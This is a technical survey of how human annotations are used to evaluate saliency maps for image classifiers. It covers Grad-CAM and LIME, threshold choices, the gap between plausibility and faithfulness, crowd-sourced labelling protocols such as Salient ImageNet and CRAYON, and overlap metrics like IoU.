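# Human judgement as ground truth for evaluating saliency maps: agreement, cost and bias

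## Saliency maps, and what a human label of one measures

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives each pixel of an image (or each word of a text) a score for how much it supposedly contributed to a model's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap laid over the image, with high scores in red. They can't simply read off from a large neural network which parts of an image it used, so they have no correct answer to check a map against. Since about 2016, many have asked people to provide one. Some show annotators the map and ask whether the highlighted area lies on the object. Others have annotators mark an area themselves and compare the map with that. Both kinds of label are often called "human ground truth", which is fair as a description of the picture, but a saliency map is meant to describe the model.

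### From a classifier's output to a map

An image classifier scores a picture for every category on a fixed list, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, and the network returned "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. A saliency map is meant to show which part of the photograph produced a given probability, which the probabilities alone don't show. Each map covers one category, so the same photograph has one map for "Labrador" and another for "electric guitar".

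Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), takes its map from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and preserves roughly where in the picture the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the raw score for the chosen category would change with each grid's values, averages that into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

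$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for category $c$ before the softmax, $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid, and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. For the networks of 2016, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches over the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a bird's leg can easily share a cell with the water around it.

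LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the image into superpixels (patches of similar, adjoining pixels), greys out random subsets of them and records the classifier's probability for each altered image. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to images closer to the original. Each superpixel's saliency is its coefficient in that model.

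Both methods produce a heatmap, but researchers still disagree on what question a heatmap should answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may be the right thing to highlight when the alternative is a shih-tzu but irrelevant when the alternative is a cat. An annotator who sees only a red patch on a dog cannot tell which question the map is meant to answer.

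### The threshold

A map has a continuous range of scores, and most questions about it need a region with an edge. The usual step is to pick a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and keep every pixel whose score $s(p)$ reaches that fraction of the maximum:

$$R_\tau = \{\,p : s(p) \ge \tau \cdot \max s\,\}$$

There is no agreed threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they turned Grad-CAM maps into boxes around objects, while *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) used 50%. Others fix the size of the region instead. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, illustrates the maps with the top 5% of the image. If a map peaks on a duck's head and fades out slowly across the pond, a high threshold keeps only the head, while a low one also takes in half the pond.

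Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the choice of threshold matters on 500 images of skin lesions, scoring the overlap between each map's region and the outline of the lesion, where 1 is a perfect match. Grad-CAM scored 0.186 with the threshold at 0.3, 0.127 at 0.5 and 0.067 at 0.7. LIME scored 0.157 at all three, because its maps consist of whole superpixels. LIME therefore ranked fourth of seven methods at 0.3 and first at 0.7, although the maps were the same. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), which concerns models that locate objects after training on category labels alone, had already reported that the best threshold varies widely between datasets and network designs, and that a fixed threshold can make a method appear to improve when its maps are no better. Aksoy's remedy is to score each map at 19 thresholds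 and take the area under the resulting curve. This works when a computer compares the map with a mask, but a person sees a heatmap in a single display, whose colour scale acts as a threshold even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

### What one can ask an annotator

People can label a picture by marking the pixels that belong to the object. This label, called an object mask, describes only the picture, so the same mask can be used with any model and any saliency method.

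People can instead be asked what they would use to recognise the object, and their answers differ consistently from object masks. In an online game called ClickMe, players marked the parts of an image that mattered for recognising what was in it. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) reports that 1,235 participants played an average of 380 images each, and that for vehicles and other inanimate things they emphasised the engines, cockpits and wheels. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) describes the same maps as favouring the "front" or "face" of an object, where a segmentation would cover all of it. A saliency map that highlights a duck's tail would therefore pass when judged against the object mask but fail against the ClickMe map. Eye tracking can also provide this kind of label, and the human reference map that Müller prints beside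 the machine-made ones comes from recorded gaze.

Both of these yield an independent mark, a region from someone who has not seen any saliency map. The alternative is a map judgement, in which the annotator sees the map and says whether it is on the object. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) collected a version of these judgements at scale, using heatmaps for single units inside a network rather than for its whole decision. Five paid workers looked at five images with their heatmaps, plus images altered to amplify whatever the unit responded to. They said whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became the label. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it, and only the amplified version made clear that the unit responded to the wires. A worker who saw only the heatmap could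 reasonably, but wrongly, have said that it was on the object.

Judging a map is quick, but the judgement applies only to that map, and the annotator answers after seeing which regions the map highlights. The answers to any of these questions can't show what the model used, because the annotator sees a picture and perhaps a heatmap but has no access to the model.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

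The standard terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it "accurately reflects" the model's true reasoning process. In work on saliency maps, plausibility mostly means how well the map matches what people consider relevant. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a usable definition of faithfulness for images, under which the map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others.

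Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it is true would not need the explanation. Human reference labels are also unsuitable, because they reflect what people think the model ought to do, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, and give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

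This is an opinion piece and rests on argument alone. A possible exception seems to be a model built so that researchers know in advance what it relies on, because a person can then check a map against that knowledge. But that check depends entirely on knowing how the model works, not on the person's sense of what is relevant to the picture. Whether plausible maps tend to be faithful in practice is a separate, empirical question. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has held up. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps it and adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, still have to ask researchers to report overlap with a marked region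 and the model's reliance as separate results.

Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with it without being part of it. A duck's head is a core feature, and the water under it is a spurious one. These definitions don't determine which features a given classifier uses. A standard network of the time correctly classified 95.4% of the images in the category "drake". Random noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any of the core regions cut it by at most 4.6.

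### The bird and the water

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a duck on a lake "waterbird", and an annotator marks the saliency map as right if it highlights the bird. For simplicity, suppose also that the model relies on either the bird or the water.

| | Map highlights the bird | Map highlights the water |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the bird** | Faithful map; annotator marks it right | Unfaithful map; annotator marks it wrong |
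| **Model relies on the water** | Unfaithful map; annotator marks it right | Faithful map; annotator marks it wrong |

The annotator's answer depends only on what the map highlights (the column), but a map is faithful only if it highlights what the model relies on (the row). The human label therefore measures faithfulness perfectly when the model relies on the bird. When the model relies on the water, the annotator rejects the faithful map and accepts the unfaithful one.

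A little arithmetic shows what this does to an average score. Let $p$ be the share of photographs on which the model relies on the bird and $q$ the share of maps that are faithful, and suppose that the two are independent. The share of maps that annotators mark right is then

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $q$, so a score of 74% could come from a model that relies on the bird in 90% of photographs with maps that are faithful 80% of the time, or from a model at 80% with maps at 90%. If $p$ is one half, the score is 50% however good the maps are. If $p$ is below one half, a more faithful method gets a lower score. Real models can use bird and water together, which makes the cases in the table less distinct, but the label still doesn't separate the model's reliance on the bird from the faithfulness of the map.

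Real models that fit the bottom row are easy to find. A standard dataset for testing this is Waterbirds, made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while in the test images each group is split evenly between the two backgrounds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network on the matching combinations only. It got 68.4% of the test images right overall and 33.4% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Qwen3-VL, a newer general-purpose model that takes images and text, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst combination when told to ignore the background. Some of that gap may come from uncertainty about which species count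 as waterbirds.

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) shows Grad-CAM maps that highlight the background for a standard network trained on Waterbirds. Such networks fail when the background changes, so the maps are probably roughly accurate about what the network relies on. An annotator asked whether the maps highlight the bird would still reject them.

Maps that highlight the background instead of the animal can be the most useful ones, because they can reveal a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed its predictions on ten images to 27 graduate students, first without LIME maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25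 named snow. Seeing the same ten images a second time may account for part of the change, since no group looked twice without maps.

A plausible but unfaithful map is harder to detect because it looks correct. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* gives indirect evidence that such maps occur. Its models differed greatly in how much noise on the object hurt their performance compared with noise on the background, yet their Grad-CAM regions overlapped the object masks to about the same degree. This would be expected if some maps highlight the object regardless of what the model uses, but averages over many images cannot show that any particular map is unfaithful.

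Someone planning an evaluation with human labels should therefore decide which question the annotators will answer, fix the category, threshold and display before anyone sees a map, and collect enough answers per image to measure agreement. They should also test whether the model relies on the object at all, using a method that doesn't depend on human opinion, such as covering parts of the image and recording the change in output. Without this test, they cannot tell which row of the table describes their case.

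## Asking people whether the highlighted region is on the object

Judging a saliency map can be as simple as answering one yes-or-no question about one heatmap. Researchers must first decide what the annotator judges, how to word the question, what to show on the screen, how many people to ask and how to combine their answers into a single label. Two large annotation projects made these decisions quite differently. Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet in 2021 to find out which visual features classifiers pick up for each category, and whether those features are core or spurious. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected answers for CRAYON, a method that retrains a classifier so that its saliency maps move onto the relevant region. Both teams hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short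 tasks for pay. Salient ImageNet's first round used 205 workers, and CRAYON had 5,893 participants across all its tasks.

### What the annotator judges

Each item in CRAYON's main task is one photograph with one Grad-CAM map. Lee and colleagues collected answers for all 4,795 training pictures of Waterbirds, 20,200 photographs of faces and 4,500 pictures from nine broad ImageNet categories such as dog and fish. In the face pictures, nearly everyone with black hair smiles and almost no one with blond hair does, so a classifier meant to detect smiles can rely on hair colour instead.

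Singla and Feizi asked about units inside a network. They used a classifier trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the units of such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. For each category, they ranked the units in the last layer before the output by the product $\bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij}$, where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over the images that the network assigned to category $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects the unit to that category. They kept the top five units for each of the 232 categories, which gave 1,160 pairs of category and unit. Each pair became one task, which used the five images that activated the unit most strongly.

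Showing five images helps because one heatmap often covers several things, and the worker can look for what the five have in common. An answer about a unit also applies to many other images. But the worker has to sum up five heatmaps in one answer, and the question includes no rule for cases where three are on the object and two are not. Singla and Feizi warn that the approach may miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

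CRAYON's second task splits this work up. Lee and colleagues represented each unit by three small image patches, cut from the pictures and positions that activated it most. They outlined each patch with a red rectangle and showed it to one participant, who judged that patch alone. The researchers combined the answers afterwards, so participants didn't have to average by eye, but they also didn't compare a unit's three patches.

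### Wording the question

For Waterbirds, participants in CRAYON's main task answered "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" For the nine ImageNet categories, "dog" or "fish" replaced "bird". Lee and colleagues included "mainly" so that people would say yes only if they strongly agreed, rather than whenever some of the highlight touched the bird. Grad-CAM's cells are so coarse that many poor maps would pass if any contact counted.

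If $R$ is the highlighted region and $O$ the object mask, the natural reading of "mainly on the bird" is

$$\frac{|R \cap O|}{|R|} > \frac{1}{2}$$

This is the share of the highlight that lies on the bird, not the share of the bird that the highlight covers, $|R \cap O|/|O|$. A map that marks only the beak therefore gets a yes, while one that marks the whole picture gets a no if the bird is small, even though it covers the whole bird. The participants had no mask or number to go by, and the word "strong" also required them to apply a threshold by eye, so two careful people could easily disagree about a map that is half on the bird.

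The question about faces was "Can you determine if the person in the image is smiling?" Participants saw a version of the photograph in which only the areas with high saliency stood out. This tests whether the highlighted region is enough for a person to recognise a smile, not where the region lies. A map that covers the whole head would get a yes, even though it includes the blond hair, which the classifier should ignore. A map on one corner of the mouth might get a no. The change of wording is reasonable because a smile has no outline as a bird does. However, Lee and colleagues still label all the answers "relevant" or "irrelevant", although those labels mean different things for faces and birds.

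Two studies from 2026 use questions of this second kind, which have a correct answer to score against. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heatmaps without telling them which category the maps were for. Participants answered "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" before learning the category and rating the map. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a heatmap beside a masked version of the picture and had to name the object. The researchers held the size of the masked region constant so that no method gained an unfair advantage by revealing more of the picture. A correct guess shows only that the region is informative to a person.

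Small changes in a definition can reverse a label. In Singla and Feizi's first trials, a spurious feature was one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers therefore called limbs spurious for the category "dog", because a dog is still recognisable without its legs in view. The final definition instead depends on whether a feature is part of the object. Workers had to choose which of three options "best describes the focus of the red region", with examples for each. A cat's whiskers are part of the main object, a baby in a bassinet and the graffiti on a freight car are separate objects, and water behind an albatross is background.

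Workers also saw the category's name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. This matters for ImageNet, where "admiral" is a butterfly.

### What appears on the screen

In CRAYON's pilot study, the usual display, a red heatmap laid over the picture, hid the content that participants had to judge. A second version, which shows the picture more clearly where saliency is higher, made the highlighted parts of white objects hard to see. Lee and colleagues therefore showed the original photograph and both versions side by side. For faces they kept only the second version, because many participants had found it sufficient and skin is rarely white enough to disappear.

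Singla and Feizi told workers to consult the amplified images only when the red region overlapped several objects, and workers seem to have made little use of them. In their written reasons for their answers, "highlighted", the task's term for the heatmaps, appears more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. The labels therefore depend mostly on the heatmaps, including in some cases where a heatmap alone may have been ambiguous.

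### From answers to a label

Salient ImageNet labelled a feature spurious if at least three of the five workers answered "separate object" or "background", counting the two answers together, and core otherwise. This made 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, across 93 categories. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) asked workers the same questions about the other 768 categories. The full dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has 4,370 core and 630 spurious features. Of its 1,000 categories, 357 have at least one spurious feature and 15 have only spurious features. (The counts for the two rounds add up to 628 spurious features, so either two labels changed or one figure is slightly off.) Researchers still use these labels. For example, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) evaluated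 saliency methods on Salient ImageNet in *Seeing Through Distractions*.

Salient ImageNet's individual answers are public, and some votes were much closer than the final labels suggest. For *feature 425*, for sunglasses, two workers chose the main object, two a separate object and one the background. The table also includes a trash can (*feature 124*), a monkey (*feature 1541*), a shoe shop (*feature 1990*), a walker hound and a crayfish. These six examples are illustrations, not a random sample. The last two columns show the results under the majority rule and, for comparison, under a rule that requires all five workers to agree on whether the feature is part of the object.

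| Category | Main object | Separate object | Background | Majority rule | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 2 | 2 | 1 | Spurious | No label |
| Trash can | 3 | 2 | 0 | Core | No label |
| Walker hound | 3 | 1 | 1 | Core | No label |
| Monkey | 1 | 3 | 1 | Spurious | No label |
| Shoe shop | 5 | 0 | 0 | Core | Core |
| Crayfish | 5 | 0 | 0 | Core | Core |

The label for the sunglasses depends on adding "separate object" and "background" together, because counting the three options separately would produce a tie between "main object" and "separate object". For the monkey, adding them together only removes a disagreement about words, because three workers called the branch a separate object and a fourth called it background. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The majority rule ignores these ratings, but weighting the answers by them would not change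 any of the six labels.

CRAYON showed each map to two participants. A map counted as relevant if both said yes and irrelevant if both said no. Lee and colleagues left maps with mixed answers out of the retraining, reasoning that the maps themselves might be ambiguous. This is sensible for retraining, which can do without some of the images, but riskier for scoring a saliency method. Suppose that 60 maps out of 100 get two yeses, 20 get two noes and 20 get mixed answers. Without the mixed maps the method scores 75%, but its score over all the maps could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how one counts the mixed ones. Excluding mixed maps also hides a fault of methods that produce many ambiguous maps. Only one participant saw each patch, and the majority answer across a unit's patches decided the unit's label.

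Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a much stricter standard. They were looking for harmful spurious features, meaning those that can trigger a category on their own with no such object in the picture, as a bird feeder can trigger "hummingbird". A machine-learning researcher marked a feature as spurious only if it met three conditions:

- An image that the computer had built up from plain grey to excite the feature mainly showed something foreign to the category.
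- The five training images with the strongest response all showed the same thing.
- The Grad-CAM maps were mostly off the object.

The researcher found 337 such features. A second person checked them and could strike any out, which left 322 in 233 categories.

That is about half of Salient ImageNet's 630, but the stricter rule explains only part of the difference. Neuhaus and colleagues also used a different network and examined ten features per category, compared with Singla and colleagues' five. Their features were combinations of units, which they argue pick out more varied groups of images than single units do. The second person could remove a wrongly marked feature but couldn't restore one that the first person had overlooked.

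No rule helps much if the annotators don't pay attention. Singla and Feizi admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, rejected short or generic reasons and paid a bonus for detailed ones. The written reasons also help in interpreting the answers. The one worker who chose "main object" for the monkey explained that this "will show us the clear image", which suggests that the worker misunderstood the task rather than saw the branch differently. *Disentangling Hallucinations* instead included one very accurate map among each participant's 31 maps and excluded anyone who got it wrong.

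### Grades and choices between maps

A yes-or-no question gives participants no way to say they are unsure. *LLEXICORP* (2025), which explains image classifiers to people without technical training, let participants answer "agree", "disagree" or "not sure". Only 61% of answers agreed with the highlighted areas, which the study attributes to participants often being unsure whether the maps showed the right place. With only two options, these participants would have had to guess, and their guesses could not have been told apart from real judgements.

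A graded scale keeps more information than a yes/no answer when a map is only partly on the object. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated each of 60 maps from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the model's decision and, separately, on whether they trusted the classification. These scales measure satisfaction, so a person could give a 5 to a map that highlights the background if it made the model's mistake obvious. People could instead rate how much of the highlight is on the object, but researchers who want a label would then have to choose a cut-off, and one person's 3 may be another's 4.

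Asking people to compare two maps of the same picture avoids the problem that people rate on different scales. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compared Grad-CAM with their variant, HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of by the average gradient for the whole map. For 250 combinations of image and category, they showed workers the two maps side by side, unlabelled and in random order. They asked which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. Five workers answered each question, giving 3,750 answers from 42 people. To check quality, Draelos and Carin compared each worker's answers with the most common answer among the other four.

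Asking about size and shape separately was a good idea, because workers who prefer large, smooth blobs can say so in those answers instead of in the focus question. The third answer to the focus question, "similar focus", is less well designed. Workers were to choose it both when the two maps were equally on the object and when neither was on it at all, so two excellent maps and two useless ones get the same answer. An extra option, "neither is on the object", would have separated these cases.

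The same format can compare models. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* presents D-RISE, a method for explaining models that draw a box around each object they find. Its crowd study applied D-RISE to a stronger and a weaker detector, labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" in random order. Workers saw the object's box and both maps, and rated which explanation was "more reasonable" on a scale from much better to much worse. The box shows which object is meant, but workers must decide for themselves what "reasonable" means. One may look for a map that fits the object tightly, and another for a map that highlights the parts they would use to recognise the object.

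Later studies had participants compare more than two maps. In *MorphoSHAP*, participants picked the best one or two from several and were told to avoid maps so broad that they were uninformative. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had participants first mark the relevant regions of a painting and then rank seven maps by how well they matched those regions. Each participant therefore had a definite standard, but it was their own. Ranking seven maps also gives 21 paired comparisons in far less time than asking about each pair separately.

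All these comparisons only rank the maps. Even the top-ranked map may be off the object, so researchers who need to know what share of maps are on it have to ask people about each map separately.

### Cases to settle in advance

Photographs often contain several objects, and the annotator has to know which one the question is about. Naming the category is enough if the picture shows a dog and a cat, but if it shows two dogs and the map highlights only one, a box like the one in the D-RISE study helps. Objects that people wear or carry are harder to judge. One worker who judged the sunglasses wrote that the red spots were mainly in the center of the faces. Another noticed the same thing but estimated that more than half of the focus was on the glasses, and chose the main object.

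Most protocols count a part of the object as the object. Under Singla and Feizi's definition, a spider's legs are core, and all five workers who saw a heatmap on a barn spider's legs answered "main object". It can be hard to decide what counts as a part. In a trash can example, three workers took the highlighted region to be the front of the can and answered "main object", while two took it to be the labels stuck to the can, which they considered a separate object. The instructions said that graffiti isn't part of a freight car, which supports the minority, but the majority rule still makes the feature core.

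When a highlight covers the object and some background, workers may disagree about which it is "mainly" on. One worker judged the walker hound's heatmaps to be mainly on the background with a slight overlap on the dog, while three others shown the same heatmaps saw the dog or its legs. For the crayfish in Salient ImageNet, a worker noticed a slight overlap with the background but chose the main object, as everyone else did. Researchers can reduce such disagreements by stating what proportion counts as "mainly" and showing a few borderline maps with the intended answer. They could also add a "both" option, which neither Salient ImageNet nor CRAYON offered.

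Context is the hardest case, because what is usually background is part of the object in some categories. All five workers accepted the heatmaps for the shoe shop, and two explained that the focus was on the goods or the shelves. In a picture of a single shoe, the same shelves would be background. Singla and colleagues found one unit, probably a detector of mountains, that workers labelled core for the categories for mountains, valleys and volcanoes but spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and skis. The label therefore depends on both the feature and the category, so annotators need to see the category's definition every time.

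A flame is spurious for "matchstick" by the same definitions, even though it is good evidence of a match. In one picture that Singla and colleagues discuss, most of the match is outside the frame, and the network gets the answer right because of the flame. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that recognises a train by its tracks, which raises the same problem as the bird and the water. Researchers who also want to know whether the tracks are a sensible clue need to ask that separately.

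## Asking people to mark the relevant region themselves

Researchers can instead ask people who haven't seen a saliency map to mark the relevant region, then use a formula to compare each map with those marks. How they collect the marks and which formula they choose can each change which saliency method comes out best.

### Outlines of the object

Researchers can avoid the expense of collecting new marks by reusing existing ones. Large image collections such as PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 kinds of object, include object masks that people drew for other purposes. *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight datasets for testing saliency methods. For two of them, 7,349 pictures of cats and dogs and 11,540 from PASCAL VOC, it used object masks as "proxies" for human explanations, on the grounds that a person explaining why a picture shows a dog would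 point to the dog. The proxy is rough, since the ClickMe players favoured the front of an object over the rest of it. Boxes are rougher still, because their corners usually contain background. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) used boxes for its ImageNet pictures, so a map that highlights grass beside a dog's legs can count as a match.

Researchers who build the images themselves get exact masks without manual annotation. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed images of clothing on unrelated photographs, so they knew which pixels belonged to the clothing.

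Some categories have no object to outline. One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets is for classifying scenes as natural or urban, and people had to mark the regions that indicate the category in all 2,086 pictures. In medical images, an untrained person often can't find the object. For the lung scans in the same benchmark, up to four radiologists outlined each nodule, and the mask is a consensus that requires at least half of them to agree.

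### Areas that people find most representative

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, wanted marks that distinguish the important parts of an object from the rest. They collected marks from 10 Mechanical Turk workers for each of 1,100 images and 400 texts. The images came from PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, and the texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts. For an image, workers used the mouse to lasso the areas that explained the object. For a film review, they selected the words and phrases that explained why it was positive or negative. Each worker started with the same two examples, which served as practice and as a check on attention.

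Overlaying the ten marks gives a layered mask in which pixels that more people included count more. For animals, people tended to choose the face, whereas a plain object mask gives the face and the tail the same weight.

Before storing the image masks, Mohseni and colleagues deleted everything outside the exact outline of the object to remove the effects of unsteady hands. That is a reasonable concern when people draw with a mouse, but the deletion also erased any background they had marked on purpose. If six of the ten people had included the rails under a train, the finished mask would not show it, and a map that highlights the rails would count as wrong even though most people agreed with it. The image masks can therefore show which parts of an object people consider important, but not whether they consider anything outside it important. A margin of a few pixels around the outline would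 have allowed for unsteady hands and still kept most of the rails. The text masks don't have this problem because the researchers left them unfiltered.

### Unblurring a picture to answer a question

A lasso records what people think is relevant but doesn't test whether they are right. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) added a test in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed people a blurred picture with a question such as "How many players are visible in the image?" and had them rub with the mouse to sharpen the regions needed to answer it. A second group then answered the same questions using only the partly sharpened pictures, and would get them wrong if the first group had revealed too little.

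Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task:

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, original picture, question and correct answer | 71.2% |
| For comparison: second group saw the original picture | 80.0% |

When people weren't shown the answer, they often stopped too early. Someone counting players who had uncovered two would answer "2" and never find the third. Showing them the answer fixed this. Adding the original picture made the marks worse, apparently because people then had to imagine what somebody who couldn't see it would need. Das and colleagues chose the version with the answer but not the original picture, and used it to collect VQA-HAT, a dataset of marks from about 800 workers for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation picture-question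 pairs.

The check shows that a marked region is sufficient for a person to answer correctly, but not that all of it is necessary, since anyone who sharpened the whole picture would pass. Das and colleagues asked people to sharpen as little as possible and paid them per task, which also rewarded speed. But *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) warns that the marks can be noisy where people sharpened irrelevant regions. There is also no obvious smallest region to aim for because, as Das and colleagues point out, people will probably still answer correctly if random pixels of a sufficient region are blacked out.

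### Eye tracking

Drawing and unblurring are deliberate, so people may mark what they think they ought to use. An eye tracker records where they look. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, built a benchmark from gaze recordings for 160 pictures in 20 categories, including zebra, pizza and umbrella. In a pilot study, 20 people first looked at each picture for five seconds with no task. In a second session, they saw the same pictures with a category label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted. Their gaze was more focused in the second session and stayed more on features of the object. Some of the difference may come from having seen the pictures before, because everyone did the sessions in the same order. Still, gaze recorded without a task, as in many older datasets, is probably a poor reference for a classifier's saliency maps.

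The full benchmark had 62 participants, but Yang and colleagues kept only the gaze recordings from people whose eyes ranged widely over the picture. They chose this group because wider-ranging gaze tended to go with better typed explanations, as rated by two data scientists (a correlation of 0.48). The reference is therefore based on people who are good at explaining a label in writing, and they may not recognise objects in a typical way.

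Gaze maps can differ in shape from the regions people draw on the same pictures. *VISER* (2026), a study of detecting fake irises, used both and found that drawings averaged over several people were typically less spread out than eye-tracking maps. A saliency method with broad, smooth maps may therefore score better against gaze, and one with compact maps better against drawings, for reasons unrelated to the model.

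### Measuring the overlap

Let $R$ be the highlighted region and $M$ the region that people marked. Boggust and colleagues use three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R \cup M|}, \qquad \text{ground-truth coverage} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the marked region and the highlight by the area in at least one of them. Ground-truth coverage, which other studies call recall, divides the overlap by the area of the marked region alone, and saliency coverage, or precision, divides it by the area of the highlight alone. CRAYON's question about the bird was in effect about saliency coverage.

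Suppose an object fills 20 cells of a 10-by-10 picture and the highlight fills 30, with an overlap of 15. The union has 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 cells, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. Ground-truth coverage is 15/20, or 0.75, and saliency coverage is 15/30, or 0.50.

These figures hold for one threshold. Suppose that the map gives 10 cells a score of 1 (8 of them on the object), 20 cells a score of 0.6 (7 on the object), 30 cells a score of 0.4 (5 on the object) and the remaining 40 cells a score of 0. The highlight of 30 cells then results from a threshold of 0.5, and other thresholds give different results:

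| Threshold | Highlighted cells | Of these, on the object | IoU | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The IoU is similar in the first and last rows, although one highlight is a small patch mostly on the object and the other covers more than half the picture. The two coverage scores distinguish these cases. Boggust and colleagues read high saliency coverage with low ground-truth coverage as a sign that the model relies on part of the object, such as a dog's face. The reverse suggests that it relies on the object and its surroundings, such as a taxi and the street. If all three scores are zero, the highlight is entirely outside the object, for example on the tracks around a locomotive. These readings assume that the map is faithful, but *Local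 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that even a map with a perfect IoU may be unfaithful.

Highlighting the whole grid would give an IoU of 0.20, because the object fills a fifth of it. With larger objects, this trivial strategy can score well. On Zhang and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs, RISE had the highest IoU of nine methods, at 0.31. RISE hides random parts of a picture many times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's score for what remains visible. Its ground-truth coverage was almost 1.00 and its saliency coverage was also 0.31, as one would expect if the highlight covered nearly the whole picture and the animal filled about 31% of it.

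Researchers have tried several ways of making the threshold matter less. Boggust and colleagues used one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps and the top five superpixels for LIME, and describe their approach as robust to this choice. In Aksoy's skin-lesion results, LIME moved from fourth place to first as the threshold rose, which is a reason to check robustness each time. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) draws a box around the highlight and reports how often it matches the true box at whichever threshold works best. This is fair to methods whose scores have different ranges, but it gives each method's best-case performance.

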